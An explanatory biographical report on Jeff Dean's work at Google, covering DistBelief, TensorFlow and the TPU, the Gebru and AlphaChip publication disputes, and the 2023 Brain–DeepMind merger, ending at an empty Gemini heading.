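# Jeff Dean's leadership of Google Brain and Google Research, and his views on AI risk

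## Building Google Brain, TensorFlow and the TPU, 2011 to 2018

Jeff Dean (born 1968) is an American computer scientist who worked at Google for almost 27 years. In 2011 he helped start Google Brain, the company's deep learning research team, and from 2018 to 2023 he headed Google Research, the division that contained it. He was then Google's chief scientist until August 2026, when he left to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. Such a network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training changes little by little until the outputs match what the builders want. Almost every well-known AI model of the 2020s is a network of this kind, and Dean's opinions about the risks of AI get attention largely because his teams built a good share of the software and chips behind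 these models.

Dean first worked on neural networks in 1990, long before they had much practical use. His undergraduate thesis at the University of Minnesota compared two ways of training them in parallel on several processors. He then dropped the subject for two decades. He wrote software at the World Health Organization to forecast the spread of HIV, earned a doctorate in Seattle on compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions), and joined Google in mid-1999. There he wrote large parts of the systems that crawl the web, index it and answer queries. With his long-time collaborator Sanjay Ghemawat he also created MapReduce, which spreads a data-processing job over thousands of machines, and the two worked with others on Bigtable, a storage system on the same scale. His later work on AI starts from the same approach of splitting up jobs that are too big for one computer.

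His posts from 2011 onward:

- **2011:** begins work on neural networks at Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects, where Google Brain starts
- **2012:** leader of Google Brain, by one account
- **April 2018:** head of Google's AI research
- **April 2023:** chief scientist, when Google merged Brain with its other AI laboratory, DeepMind
- **August 2026:** leaves Google for Discovery Loop

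The first two entries are uncertain. Some histories name Andrew Ng, then a Stanford professor, and the Google researcher Greg Corrado as the founders of Google Brain. Others name Dean and Ng, or all three. Some accounts date Dean's leadership to 2012, while others call him a founder or an early member and give no date. By 2021 he shared the leadership with Geoffrey Hinton and Zoubin Ghahramani.

### DistBelief: one network on thousands of machines

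The team's first problem was the size of its networks. Researchers had begun to train networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. But a GPU of the time typically had less than six gigabytes of memory, and GPUs did little to speed up the training of networks that did not fit. In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012), Dean, Corrado and colleagues described DistBelief, a software system that instead trained a single network on the ordinary processors of Google's data centres. They had considered using MapReduce but rejected it because training repeats the same calculation many times, and MapReduce suits jobs that pass through the data once.

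DistBelief divides the work in two ways. It can cut one copy of a network into pieces and put each piece on its own machine, so that the machines exchange numbers only where a connection crosses a boundary. It can also run many copies of the whole network at the same time. The method for the many copies has the name Downpour SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network by small corrections. It goes like this:

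1. The system divides the training examples into subsets and gives one subset to each copy of the network.
2. A copy fetches the current weights from the parameter servers, a group of machines that hold the master version. With ten servers, each holds a tenth of the weights.
3. The copy works through a small batch of examples and computes a gradient, Δw, which tells it for every weight how a change would raise or lower the error.
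4. The copy sends the gradient to the servers, and they correct the master version: w′ = w − ηΔw, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.
5. The copy returns to step 2 without waiting for the others.

Step 5 is the unusual one. In ordinary synchronous training, every copy has to finish its batch before any of them moves on, so one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. Downpour removes the wait but makes the gradients less accurate, because other copies have usually changed the weights by the time a copy sends the gradient it computed from the old ones. Dean and colleagues conceded that there was "little theoretical grounding" for doing this with neural networks, but they found that it worked.

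Two additions kept it stable. The team let a single copy train alone for a while before starting the others. They also used Adagrad, an existing method that gives each weight its own learning rate. For weight *i* at step *K* the rate is

η(i,K) = γ / √(Δw(i,1)² + Δw(i,2)² + … + Δw(i,K)²)

where γ is a constant. A weight that has already received large corrections therefore moves in smaller and smaller steps, which damps the jolts from out-of-date gradients. That, at least, was the team's guess about why it helped.

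The gains depended heavily on the neural network. A speech-recognition network of 42 million parameters ran 2.2 times faster on eight machines than on one, but adding more machines slowed it down because of the traffic between them. An image network of 1.7 billion parameters ran more than twelve times faster on 81 machines, which was still only about 15% of a perfect speed-up. Running many copies of a network worked better. With 200 copies and Adagrad, the speech network reached the same accuracy as on a GPU in less than a tenth of the time. But Dean and colleagues did not give the two sides equal computing resources, and a large cluster ought to beat one GPU. The comparison does show that Google could use spare processors to speed up training, which was very useful to a company that owned so many of them.

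### The cat experiment

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), which Dean co-wrote with seven others, describes the best-known use of DistBelief. The team tested whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled pictures. They trained a nine-layer network of about a billion parameters on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, shrunk to 200 by 200 pixels. The largest comparable networks at the time had around 10 million parameters. The network's only task was to encode each picture and then rebuild it from the code. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores, with each copy of the network spread over 169 machines.

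After training, Le and colleagues tested how well each of the network's neurons, its individual computing units, separated faces from other pictures. The best scored 81.7%. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple image filters scored 74%. When they removed pictures with detectable faces from the training data and trained again, the best neuron scored only 72.5%, good evidence that the original neuron had learned from faces and not from some accident of the test. The same procedure also found a neuron that responded to human bodies and, famously, one that responded to cats.

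The cat neuron was right about 75% of the time on a test where always answering "no cat" would score about 65%. The network had no label for cats, and the researchers identified the neuron using labelled pictures. The popular story that a computer watched YouTube and discovered the cat therefore slightly overstates the result.

The ImageNet result was stronger. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the task was to sort them into about 22,000 categories. Le and colleagues trained the network further using the labels, and it got 15.8% right. The previous best was 9.3%, and random guessing gets less than 0.005%. As a control, they trained the same network on the labels alone, and it reached 13.6%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without any unlabelled training. On an older version with 10,000 categories, the improvement depended on the unlabelled training. The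 network scored 19.2% with it and 16.1% without it, slightly below the earlier record of 16.7%.

The lesson Google took from this work, that scale mattered, held up, but its choice of hardware did not. In 2012 another group got record results on a different image task with two GPUs in six days. Dean and his co-authors pointed out this contrast in 2016, when they presented TensorFlow, DistBelief's successor.

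### TensorFlow

DistBelief was fast but awkward to experiment with. To try a new training method, researchers had to change the parameter servers' code, which was in C++, a demanding language, while most of them worked in Python or something like it. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the main reason for starting over.

In TensorFlow, a program first describes its calculation as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as multiplying two matrices or adding a number, and the lines between nodes carry tensors, which are arrays of numbers. For a simple layer that computes Wx + b, one node multiplies the input x by the weights W and the next adds b. Special nodes called variables store W and b between steps. Correcting the weights is also an operation in the graph. This removes the need for a parameter server as a separate, protected part of the system, because users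 can build one from ordinary nodes or build something else.

The graph also separates what to compute from where to compute it. When the user asks for a result, TensorFlow cuts the graph down to the nodes needed for that result and places each one on a device. Every operation can have separate implementations for ordinary processors, GPUs and other hardware, and TensorFlow uses the one that matches the device. When connected nodes are on different devices, TensorFlow automatically adds the communication between them. In principle, the same program can train on a cluster of GPUs, serve users from Google's own chips, and run on a phone.

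Google released TensorFlow as open-source software in 2015. In a May 2016 paper, Abadi and colleagues reported that more than 60 teams at Google had used it over the preceding year. A companion white paper with the same short title, *TensorFlow* (2016), traces the design to experience with more than a hundred machine-learning projects in Google's research and products.

With TensorFlow, the team also revisited DistBelief's asynchronous training, in which copies of the model did not wait for one another. Many engineers had come to think that large-scale training had to work that way. Abadi and colleagues tried synchronous training again and got encouraging results, in line with other recent work. Dean co-wrote both the DistBelief and TensorFlow papers, so he was partly correcting his own earlier decision.

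TensorFlow is less prominent than it was in 2016. Researchers now mostly use PyTorch, which came from Meta, or JAX, a later Google framework. *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat's April 2026 product announcement, lists JAX, PyTorch and three more specialised tools as software that Google's newest AI chips support, but does not list TensorFlow. The omission does not prove that TensorFlow has stopped working on the chips, but it does show which users Google is trying to attract. For its largest training runs, Google pairs JAX with Pathways, which Dean also worked on and which coordinates very large numbers of chips.

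### The Tensor Processing Unit

TensorFlow's ability to run on different hardware mattered to Google because the company had started to make its own. Its engineers had discussed special chips for the data centres as early as 2006 but decided against them, since the few programs that would benefit could run almost free on spare capacity. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that this changed in 2013, when a projection showed that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising the speech. The company started a rush project to build a chip that would deliver ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money. The first Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, was in use fifteen months later.

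The first TPU was built only for inference, which means running networks that have already been trained. Google bought GPUs for training. Inference tolerates imprecise arithmetic, so the designers used 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values, instead of the much finer fractions used in training. Multiplying two 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. That left room for a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers (65,536 in total), 25 times as many as on the GPU that Google compared it with.

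The grid also saves energy by reducing reads from memory, which use more power than arithmetic. The chip reads each number once and passes it along. It first loads a block of weights into the grid, and inputs then enter from the left. Each multiplier multiplies its weight by the input, adds the product to a running sum and passes the results to its neighbours on the next clock tick, so the calculation moves across the grid as a diagonal wave.

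The chip's top speed follows from three numbers. Each of the 65,536 multipliers does two operations per tick, one multiplication and one addition, and the clock ticks 700 million times a second:

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 = 91,750,400,000,000

Jouppi and colleagues' paper gives the TPU's peak speed as 92 trillion operations a second. Across six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work, the chip averaged 21.4 trillion, ranging from 2.8 to 86 trillion. Memory was the bottleneck. To keep the chip busy, a program had to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for every byte of weights fetched, and the networks for tasks like translation did fewer than 100. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the faster memory of a contemporary GPU would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed, but the schedule had left no time to design for it.

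Even so it beat the alternatives by a wide margin. They compared it with an Intel Haswell processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both in use in the same data centres in 2015:

| | Speed per chip | Performance per watt, whole server | Performance per watt, without the host processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU against Intel Haswell | 14.5 to 29 times | 17 to 34 times | 41 to 83 times |
| TPU against Nvidia K80 | 13 to 15 times | 14 to 16 times | 25 to 29 times |

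The lower and upper figures come from two ways of averaging the six networks. Part of the TPU's advantage over the GPU came from its performance under response-time limits. One application had to respond within seven milliseconds 99% of the time. To meet that limit, the K80 GPU had to process small batches, which used only 37% of its capacity. The TPU reached 80% because it had few of the features that raise other chips' average speed but make individual response times unpredictable.

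Google's own engineers made these measurements. The largest figures should be adjusted down because the Intel chip ran its networks in floating-point arithmetic while the TPU used 8-bit numbers. When Jouppi and colleagues ran an 8-bit version of one network on the Intel chip, it was about 3.5 times faster. If the others had gained as much, they wrote, the 41 to 83 in the table would have fallen to 12 to 24. A newer Nvidia chip, the P40, could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but it was not available in early 2015. Even after the adjustment, the TPU's advantage over the Intel chip is a factor of ten or more, which is rare between commercial products of the same year.

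### The TPU in 2026

Google developed the TPU to avoid building data centres, and now also sells it. The current generation, the eighth, was announced in April 2026 and has two chip designs, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Up to 9,600 of the training chips work together as one unit, with a combined speed of 121 billion billion operations a second. That is about 12,600 trillion per chip, well over a hundred times the figure for the first TPU, although the two figures refer to different kinds of arithmetic. Memory is still the main bottleneck, and the inference chip has 384 megabytes on the chip itself, compared with 28 on the first TPU.

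The newest TPU versions date from 9 November 2026. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) presented one system for confidential data and another for models that take in very long inputs, and put the number of TPU customers at nearly 100. Neither system contains a new chip, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers*. The 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, and the 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package. Google gave no prices or release dates.

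The largest outside user is probably Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's. Liu (2026), in *谷歌加速挑战英伟达*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes deals giving Anthropic access to as many as a million TPUs in October 2025 and several gigawatts of additional capacity in April 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the filing listed about $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs together. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, attributes roughly half of that to TPUs. These sums are commitments to future spending.

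Deutscher (2026) reported in *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* that Oracle will also offer TPUs in its cloud, and Liu puts the start in 2027. OpenAI's reported plans to buy TPUs are less certain. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* relies on one unnamed person, and as of 10 November neither OpenAI nor Google had confirmed a purchase.

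Meta already serves AI models to its users on TPUs through PyTorch, in most cases without rewriting them for JAX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. In October 2026 Google also released TorchTPU, free software that lets PyTorch programs run directly on its chips. In 2016 Google used its own framework, TensorFlow, to move programs between chips, but it is now making its chips work with PyTorch, which Meta developed.

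### What Dean built and what he backed

Popular accounts tend to credit Dean with all of these systems. The papers support a narrower claim, and a different one for each system.

Dean's technical contribution appears most clearly in DistBelief. He is the first author of the paper, and the design draws on his earlier work on MapReduce. The paper's second training method, Sandblaster, gives duplicate copies of unfinished work to idle machines and uses whichever result arrives first, a technique Dean and his co-authors took from MapReduce. On the cat experiment paper, Quoc Le is listed first and Dean near the end. The 2016 TensorFlow paper lists its 22 authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed most, but biographies describe Dean as the main designer and programmer of the first version.

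Other people did most of the TPU's design. Norman Jouppi was the senior architect, and in their paper on the chip, he and his colleagues give special thanks to Luiz Barroso and James Laudon for helping to start the project. Dean is listed alphabetically among more than seventy authors. All of them except David Patterson worked on the chip, so Dean contributed something, but the paper does not specify what. His thinking is visible in the rule that 99 out of 100 answers must arrive on time, for which the paper cites a 2013 article by Dean and Barroso on why the slowest responses matter most in large systems.

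Dean contributed to much of Google Brain's other work in these years only as a manager, by hiring people and getting them computers. For example, he did not co-write the 2017 paper that introduced the group's most influential result, the Transformer, which is the network design that later language models are based on.

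## Running Google's AI research and the disputes over publication, 2018 to 2022

In April 2018 John Giannandrea, who ran both search and AI at Google, left for Apple. Google split his role, giving search to Ben Gomes and AI to Dean, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Apple Just Poached Google's AI Chief. Now Maybe Siri Will Get Smarter*. Dean also kept his post at Google Brain, according to Engadget (2018), so he now led all of Google Research as well as its best-known team.

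Other people handled much of Brain's daily management. Megan Kacholia was a vice president, and below her Samy Bengio managed researchers, including the Ethical AI team, which studied the social harm AI can do. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru co-led that team. Gebru had become known for a 2018 study of facial recognition software, which found that the software made errors on up to 35% of dark-skinned women and almost no white men.

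### Publication review

Google researchers needed the company's approval before submitting a paper to a conference or journal. They entered it in an internal system called PubApprove, where reviewers cleared it or asked for changes. According to The Verge's report on "sensitive topics" review (2020), the standard check was meant to stop researchers from accidentally revealing trade secrets. Dean described a broader process that required two weeks, in which papers often needed changes and reviewers found some unsuitable for submission.

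Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Brain, described the review process differently. Information Age quoted him as saying that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The difference mattered at the end of 2020, when Google rejected a paper partly because of the research it left out.

### The Gebru case

The paper was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru wrote with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others, including four more Google employees. It concerned large language models, which learn to predict text from huge amounts of writing. Google was already using one in its search engine. Bender, Gebru and colleagues made four main criticisms in the published version (2021). Training such models uses a lot of energy, and the people worst hit by climate change benefit least from them.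 Text from the internet overrepresents some groups and contains racist and sexist material, and the datasets are too large for anyone to check. The models manipulate the form of language without understanding it, so high test scores can send research in the wrong direction. Readers also tend to see meaning in fluent text even when there is none. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to weigh the costs before starting and to collect only as much data as they could document.

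Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Dean himself had encouraged Gebru to consider the possible downsides of these models. In an open letter reported on by VentureBeat (2020), the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change said that Bengio and a subject expert had approved the paper in September and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it. Vice reports that the paper was formally submitted for internal review on 7 October and approved the next day.

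In late November Kacholia called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. She told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several team members by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing criticisms of the paper but told him only to read it aloud to Gebru. By Gebru's account, the criticisms were that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak, and the document contained no specific edits. Gebru replied with six pages of questions and arguments.

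On Tuesday 1 December, after Kacholia had asked again for confirmation, Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to prepare her team. In the other, sent to an internal list for women at Brain, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and advised colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for the results.

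Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day and wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She also said that parts of Gebru's email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru announced that Google had fired her, but Google maintained that she had resigned.

Dean gave his reasons in an email to staff on 3 December, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* and which he later put online himself. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback. A cross-functional team had then decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". According to Dean, the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models and the problem of bias but ignored recent research on improving efficiency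 and reducing bias. He took responsibility for the decision jointly with Kacholia. He objected to Gebru's demand for the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and wrote that he accepted "her decision to resign".

Gebru replied that she had only asked for conditions and had meant to discuss a leaving date after her holiday. Her team wrote that Google applied the review policy unevenly and in a discriminatory way, according to The Verge's report on Sundar Pichai's apology (2020). The Walkout letter used data from internal reviews to dispute the two-week rule, and stated that the authors had received no written feedback and no chance to revise. Dean wrote in his email that they did get feedback, and the two accounts are compatible if he meant the document that Bengio read aloud. But an author can't do much with anonymous criticism that she isn't allowed to read.

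About 1,600 Google employees had signed the letter by 7 December and 2,700 by late January, when it had close to 6,000 signatures in total (Fortune, 2021).

"Resignation" is a poor description of what happened. Gebru threatened to leave at a later date if her conditions were not met. Google chose the date, cut off her email and gave her conduct as a reason for the hurry. The scientific complaint is harder to judge because the authors later revised the paper. The published version cites sources they consulted in January 2021 and discusses several ways to make models smaller and cheaper, so it doesn't show how much the draft left out. According to Simonite, many AI researchers who read the draft found it neither controversial nor especially remarkable.

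### Sensitive topics, Mitchell's firing and Dean's apology

On 23 December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had an additional review for research on "sensitive topics". Employees who wanted to study bias in Google's own services had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams first. The other topics reportedly included China, Israel, religion, location data and the oil industry. Unlike a check for trade secrets, this review gave the people responsible for Google's reputation a say in research about Google, which is close to what Gebru's supporters had accused the company of doing. Google responded in BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* that hundreds of its people worked on responsible AI and had released more than 200 publications in a year.

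Mitchell, the team's other leader, believed that discrimination had contributed to Gebru's exit. She wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept about such incidents, according to Simonite's sources. Google suspended her account access in January and fired her on 19 February 2021. It said she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data from its network, Fortune (2021) reported. If she did, that would be a serious breach at most companies. Her firing also meant that within three months Google had removed both leaders of the team whose job was to criticise its technology.

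On the day of the firing, Google announced the results of its internal investigation into Gebru's departure. Dean apologised and acknowledged that the company should have handled the departure differently. He promised a clearer procedure for approving papers, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The day before, Google had put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of a new central organisation for responsible AI. Bengio, who had publicly supported both women, resigned in April, and Zoubin Ghahramani took over his duties.

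### The carbon estimate

Dean's objection about energy is the easiest to test. The environmental section of Bender and colleagues' paper draws on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell, then a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, and two co-authors. They estimated that one Google project emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Bender and colleagues compared this with the 5 tonnes that an average person is responsible for in a year.

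The project was a neural architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate networks to find a better design. Google's search tried 15,000 candidates and used 979 million training steps. Strubell's team assumed that each step needed eight GPUs and multiplied:

8 GPUs × 979,000,000 steps × 0.00028 hours per step × 0.2855 pounds per GPU-hour ≈ 626,000 pounds, or 284 tonnes

In April 2021, four months after Gebru left, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, with Dean as the last of nine authors, put the real figure at 3.2 tonnes. Four differences explain nearly all of the gap:

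| | Strubell's assumption | Google's search | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained | Large version | Base version | 2.33 times |
| Batch size at each step | 32,768, on eight chips | 4,096, on one chip | 8 times |
| Chip (computation per unit of energy) | Nvidia P100 GPU | TPU v2 | 3.28 times |
| Data centre's total energy, relative to its computers' | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.44 times |

2.33 × 8 × 3.28 × 1.44 ≈ 88

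The biggest mistake by Strubell's team was to assume that the researchers had searched with full-size networks. To save money, the researchers had searched with small networks and then enlarged the best ones. This mistake alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Google's efficient chips and data centre account for the remaining factor of nearly 5.

Strubell later called Dean's figures "technically more correct" than her own, but said this was mainly because he had access to proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of Google's data centres. In a 2023 podcast episode, Bender and Hanna's *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*, she similarly said that Google had not disclosed its numbers and then got upset about outsiders' estimates. Her team had made clear that it was modelling particular GPUs on an average electricity supply, and had left the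 TPU entries blank.

This is a fair answer to the factor of 5, though carbon intensity is a bad example. Google's data centre in Georgia emitted 0.431 kilograms per kilowatt-hour at the time, slightly above the US average of 0.423. It is a weaker answer to the 18.7, because outsiders could have learned about the small networks from the original paper on the search. Patterson and colleagues, who included all of that paper's authors, conceded that the information was scattered over several subsections and easy to misread.

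The timing also weakens Dean's case. In December 2020 he faulted the draft for ignoring research on efficiency, but the detailed correction did not come out until the following April, so Gebru and her co-authors could not have cited it.

The concern about large models remains despite the correction. Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the mistaken figure for the search. Their estimates for Google's own large models were lower, from 4.3 to 96 tonnes. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, including Strubell, cite company reports of far higher emissions for later models, about 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 for Meta's Llama 3.

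Dean did have reason to be annoyed about how people used the number. Newspapers turned it into the claim that training one AI model pollutes as much as five cars do over their lifetimes. Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* puts the emissions of the search at about 1,300 times those of training the network it found, and a search has to run only once. Strubell agrees that the press misused the estimate, but she objects that Dean, a far more powerful researcher, kept bringing up her old mistake in public when he could have discussed newer estimates and much bigger models.

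### AlphaChip

The other long dispute of these years was about a paper that Google did publish. In June 2021 *Nature* printed a method for laying out computer chips by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, with Dean as the last author. Google used it for the TPU and later named it AlphaChip. It arranges one block of a chip at a time. A block contains some large components, mostly memories, called macros, and a great many tiny logic circuits called standard cells. The method goes roughly like this:

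1. Software groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. A neural network puts the macros on a grid, one after another.
3. A conventional program places the clusters around them.
4. The system scores the finished layout: cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density, where λ and γ set how much crowded wiring and crowded components count.
5. The network adjusts its weights to make low-cost layouts more likely, and tries again.

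Learning from a score in this way is called reinforcement learning. The score is only a proxy for the chip's speed and power use, which take much longer to work out. The network can also train on other blocks before it starts on the one it has to lay out, which is called pre-training.

Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google researcher, doubted the results. He and several colleagues, including the chip-design specialist Igor Markov, argued in a critique that older methods did better. In February 2022 a Google committee refused to let them publish it, saying the experiments did not support the conclusions. Google fired Chatterjee the next month, and he sued the company in California.

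Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean gave their account in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). It quotes a sworn declaration from the lawsuit, which states that the whistleblower told a Google investigator he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. Goldie and colleagues also report that they gave the committee short scripts that produced much better results for their method than the critique had reported. They call the committee independent, but it was a Google committee, and Dean was both an author of the disputed paper and the head of Google's research.

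In February 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt Google's method and compared it with commercial software and with simulated annealing, an old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Google's method often did worse. Markov combined their results with those of the rejected critique in a paper that accused Mirhoseini and Goldie's team of cherry-picking and misreporting. Goldie and colleagues answer that he gave no evidence for this, hid that he had co-written the critique, and did not mention that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

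Their technical reply is that Cheng's team did not test the published method:

| | *Nature* paper | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours, on 20 blocks | None |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 |
| Chip manufacturing process | Below 7 nanometres | 45 and 12 nanometres |

The missing pre-training matters most, but its effect depends on how long the network then trains. On Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to come close to the result a pre-trained one reached in six. A test without pre-training can therefore still be fair if it runs long enough. Goldie and colleagues argue that this test was too short, because Cheng's team published training curves for four of its six test blocks and the network had not finished learning on any of them. Cheng's team had defended the lack of pre-training by saying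 that Google's open-source code did not support it. Goldie and colleagues say it always did, since pre-training just means running the program on several examples.

They also disagree about whether the cost in step 4 predicts a good chip. Cheng's team measured the correlation between the cost and the properties of the finished design. It was 0.257 for wire length and 0.048 for power, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Goldie and colleagues call this "weak but positive" and say language models also learn from a noisy signal. The correlation for power is close to zero. But the figures come from one block on an old 45-nanometre process, and Cheng's team left out layouts with a cost of 0.9 or more, which excluded most of its own results.

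*Nature* opened an investigation and had the paper reviewed a second time. Goldie and colleagues quote a message from one of the journal's editors, who had concluded by April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". The journal published an addendum that September and removed its warning note.

The best evidence for AlphaChip is that Google uses it. The company put 10 AlphaChip layouts into one TPU model in 2020, 15 into another in 2021 and 25 into a third in 2022. It is hard to believe that Google would accept worse chips in a project that costs billions to protect a research paper, as Markov suggested it might. In a blind test on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020, Google's engineers preferred AlphaChip to one leading commercial program by 13 to 4 and to another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google didn't name the programs because their licences forbid public comparisons.

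This evidence makes fraud unlikely, but it does not establish that the method beats the best alternatives, because outsiders can't repeat the main experiments on either side. Most of the blocks in the *Nature* paper are secret TPU designs. Cheng's 12-nanometre designs are also proprietary, and Goldie and colleagues write that they asked more than ten times for the files behind the 45-nanometre results but did not get them. A fair test would need an open design for a modern manufacturing process, and they knew of none.

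## Chief scientist, Gemini and the departure from Google, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It was based on the Transformer, which Dean's division had invented. Google had a comparable Transformer-based chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the general public. At a staff meeting in December, an employee asked whether this was a missed opportunity.

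Dean and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answered, and CNBC reported their remarks, none of which concerned existential risk. Dean said that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur. Gizmodo reported that the two men worried that a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products. Dean did want to release something, and told staff that Google was looking to put language models into products more visibly. He also conceded that chatbots met a need people seemed to have, as 9to5Google (2022) reported.

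The caution was reasonable. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* recounts that Microsoft had to limit its own new chatbot in February 2023 after users reported wrong and sometimes unhinged answers. But Google's caution didn't last. The company had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. By April 2023 it had a public chatbot, Bard. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that employees were by then complaining that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up.

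### Holding back research papers

The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Dean had told his staff in February to hold back their research. According to Fox Business' summary of the report, *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, the new policy let researchers release AI papers only after Google had had the chance to use the findings in its products. One reason was a concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

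This was a reversal for Dean. In 2004, he and Sanjay Ghemawat had published the design of MapReduce, which was then central to Google's business. A writer in the London Review of Books (2025) finds it astonishing that the company let them. As head of research, Dean wrote a long post early each year about his teams' public work, which he calls a "great pleasure" on his Google staff page, *Jeffrey Dean*. His division had published several hundred AI studies since 2019.

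The earlier publication disputes had been about work critical of Google, but under the new rule the company was most likely to delay the most useful papers.

Google's reported motive was commercial. OpenAI was also becoming more secretive, but its co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that very powerful AI would be too dangerous to share. In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, an interview that July with Patel (2023), Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's other AI laboratory, DeepMind, cited both commercial considerations and the danger that malicious people could repurpose systems they were unable to build themselves. Google later tightened its publication rules further with a six-month embargo on papers it considers strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

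### The 2023 merger

On 20 April 2023 Pichai announced that Google Brain and DeepMind would merge into Google DeepMind. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and let it work separately, mostly on games and scientific problems such as the shapes of proteins, while Brain stayed closer to Google's products. Both groups were now working on large language models, which need enormous amounts of computing power. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that even Google did not have enough for two such projects.

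The memo by Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, divided Dean's old job. Hassabis took over Brain as chief executive of the new unit. James Manyika, a senior vice president, took over the rest of Google Research, including algorithms, quantum computing, health and responsible AI. Dean became Google's chief scientist, serving both units and reporting to Pichai. He was to help set research direction and lead the most important technical projects, starting with a series of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

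Pichai called this an "elevated role". Two unnamed people told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be true, because Dean gained a say in the work of DeepMind, which had never been part of his division, and kept his influence over Google's most important model, but he no longer directly ran a research division. A chief scientist without large teams has to persuade the people who run them, and decisions such as which papers to release or which products to delay now lay more with Hassabis, Manyika and Pichai.

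Hassabis told Patel that the merger came out of discussions among the groups' leaders, and that Pichai had not simply imposed it. He also said that AI was entering more of an engineering phase, in which even Google had to concentrate on a few projects. This may help explain why Hassabis got the top job. 94040's *Google*, a newsletter article, quotes a former senior engineer who told Wired that Dean "let people do their thing", while DeepMind "felt like an army". Dean's style suits a laboratory with many independent projects better than one with a single urgent project.

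In 2024 Pichai further expanded Hassabis's responsibilities by giving him the team behind the Gemini chatbot, which had belonged to the search and advertising division. The Information described the move as correcting a mistake in the original merger. When Dean left in 2026, the New York Times reported that his profile had waned. The change in his formal position fits that description, but his technical work was still central to Google's AI effort.

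### Technical lead of Gemini

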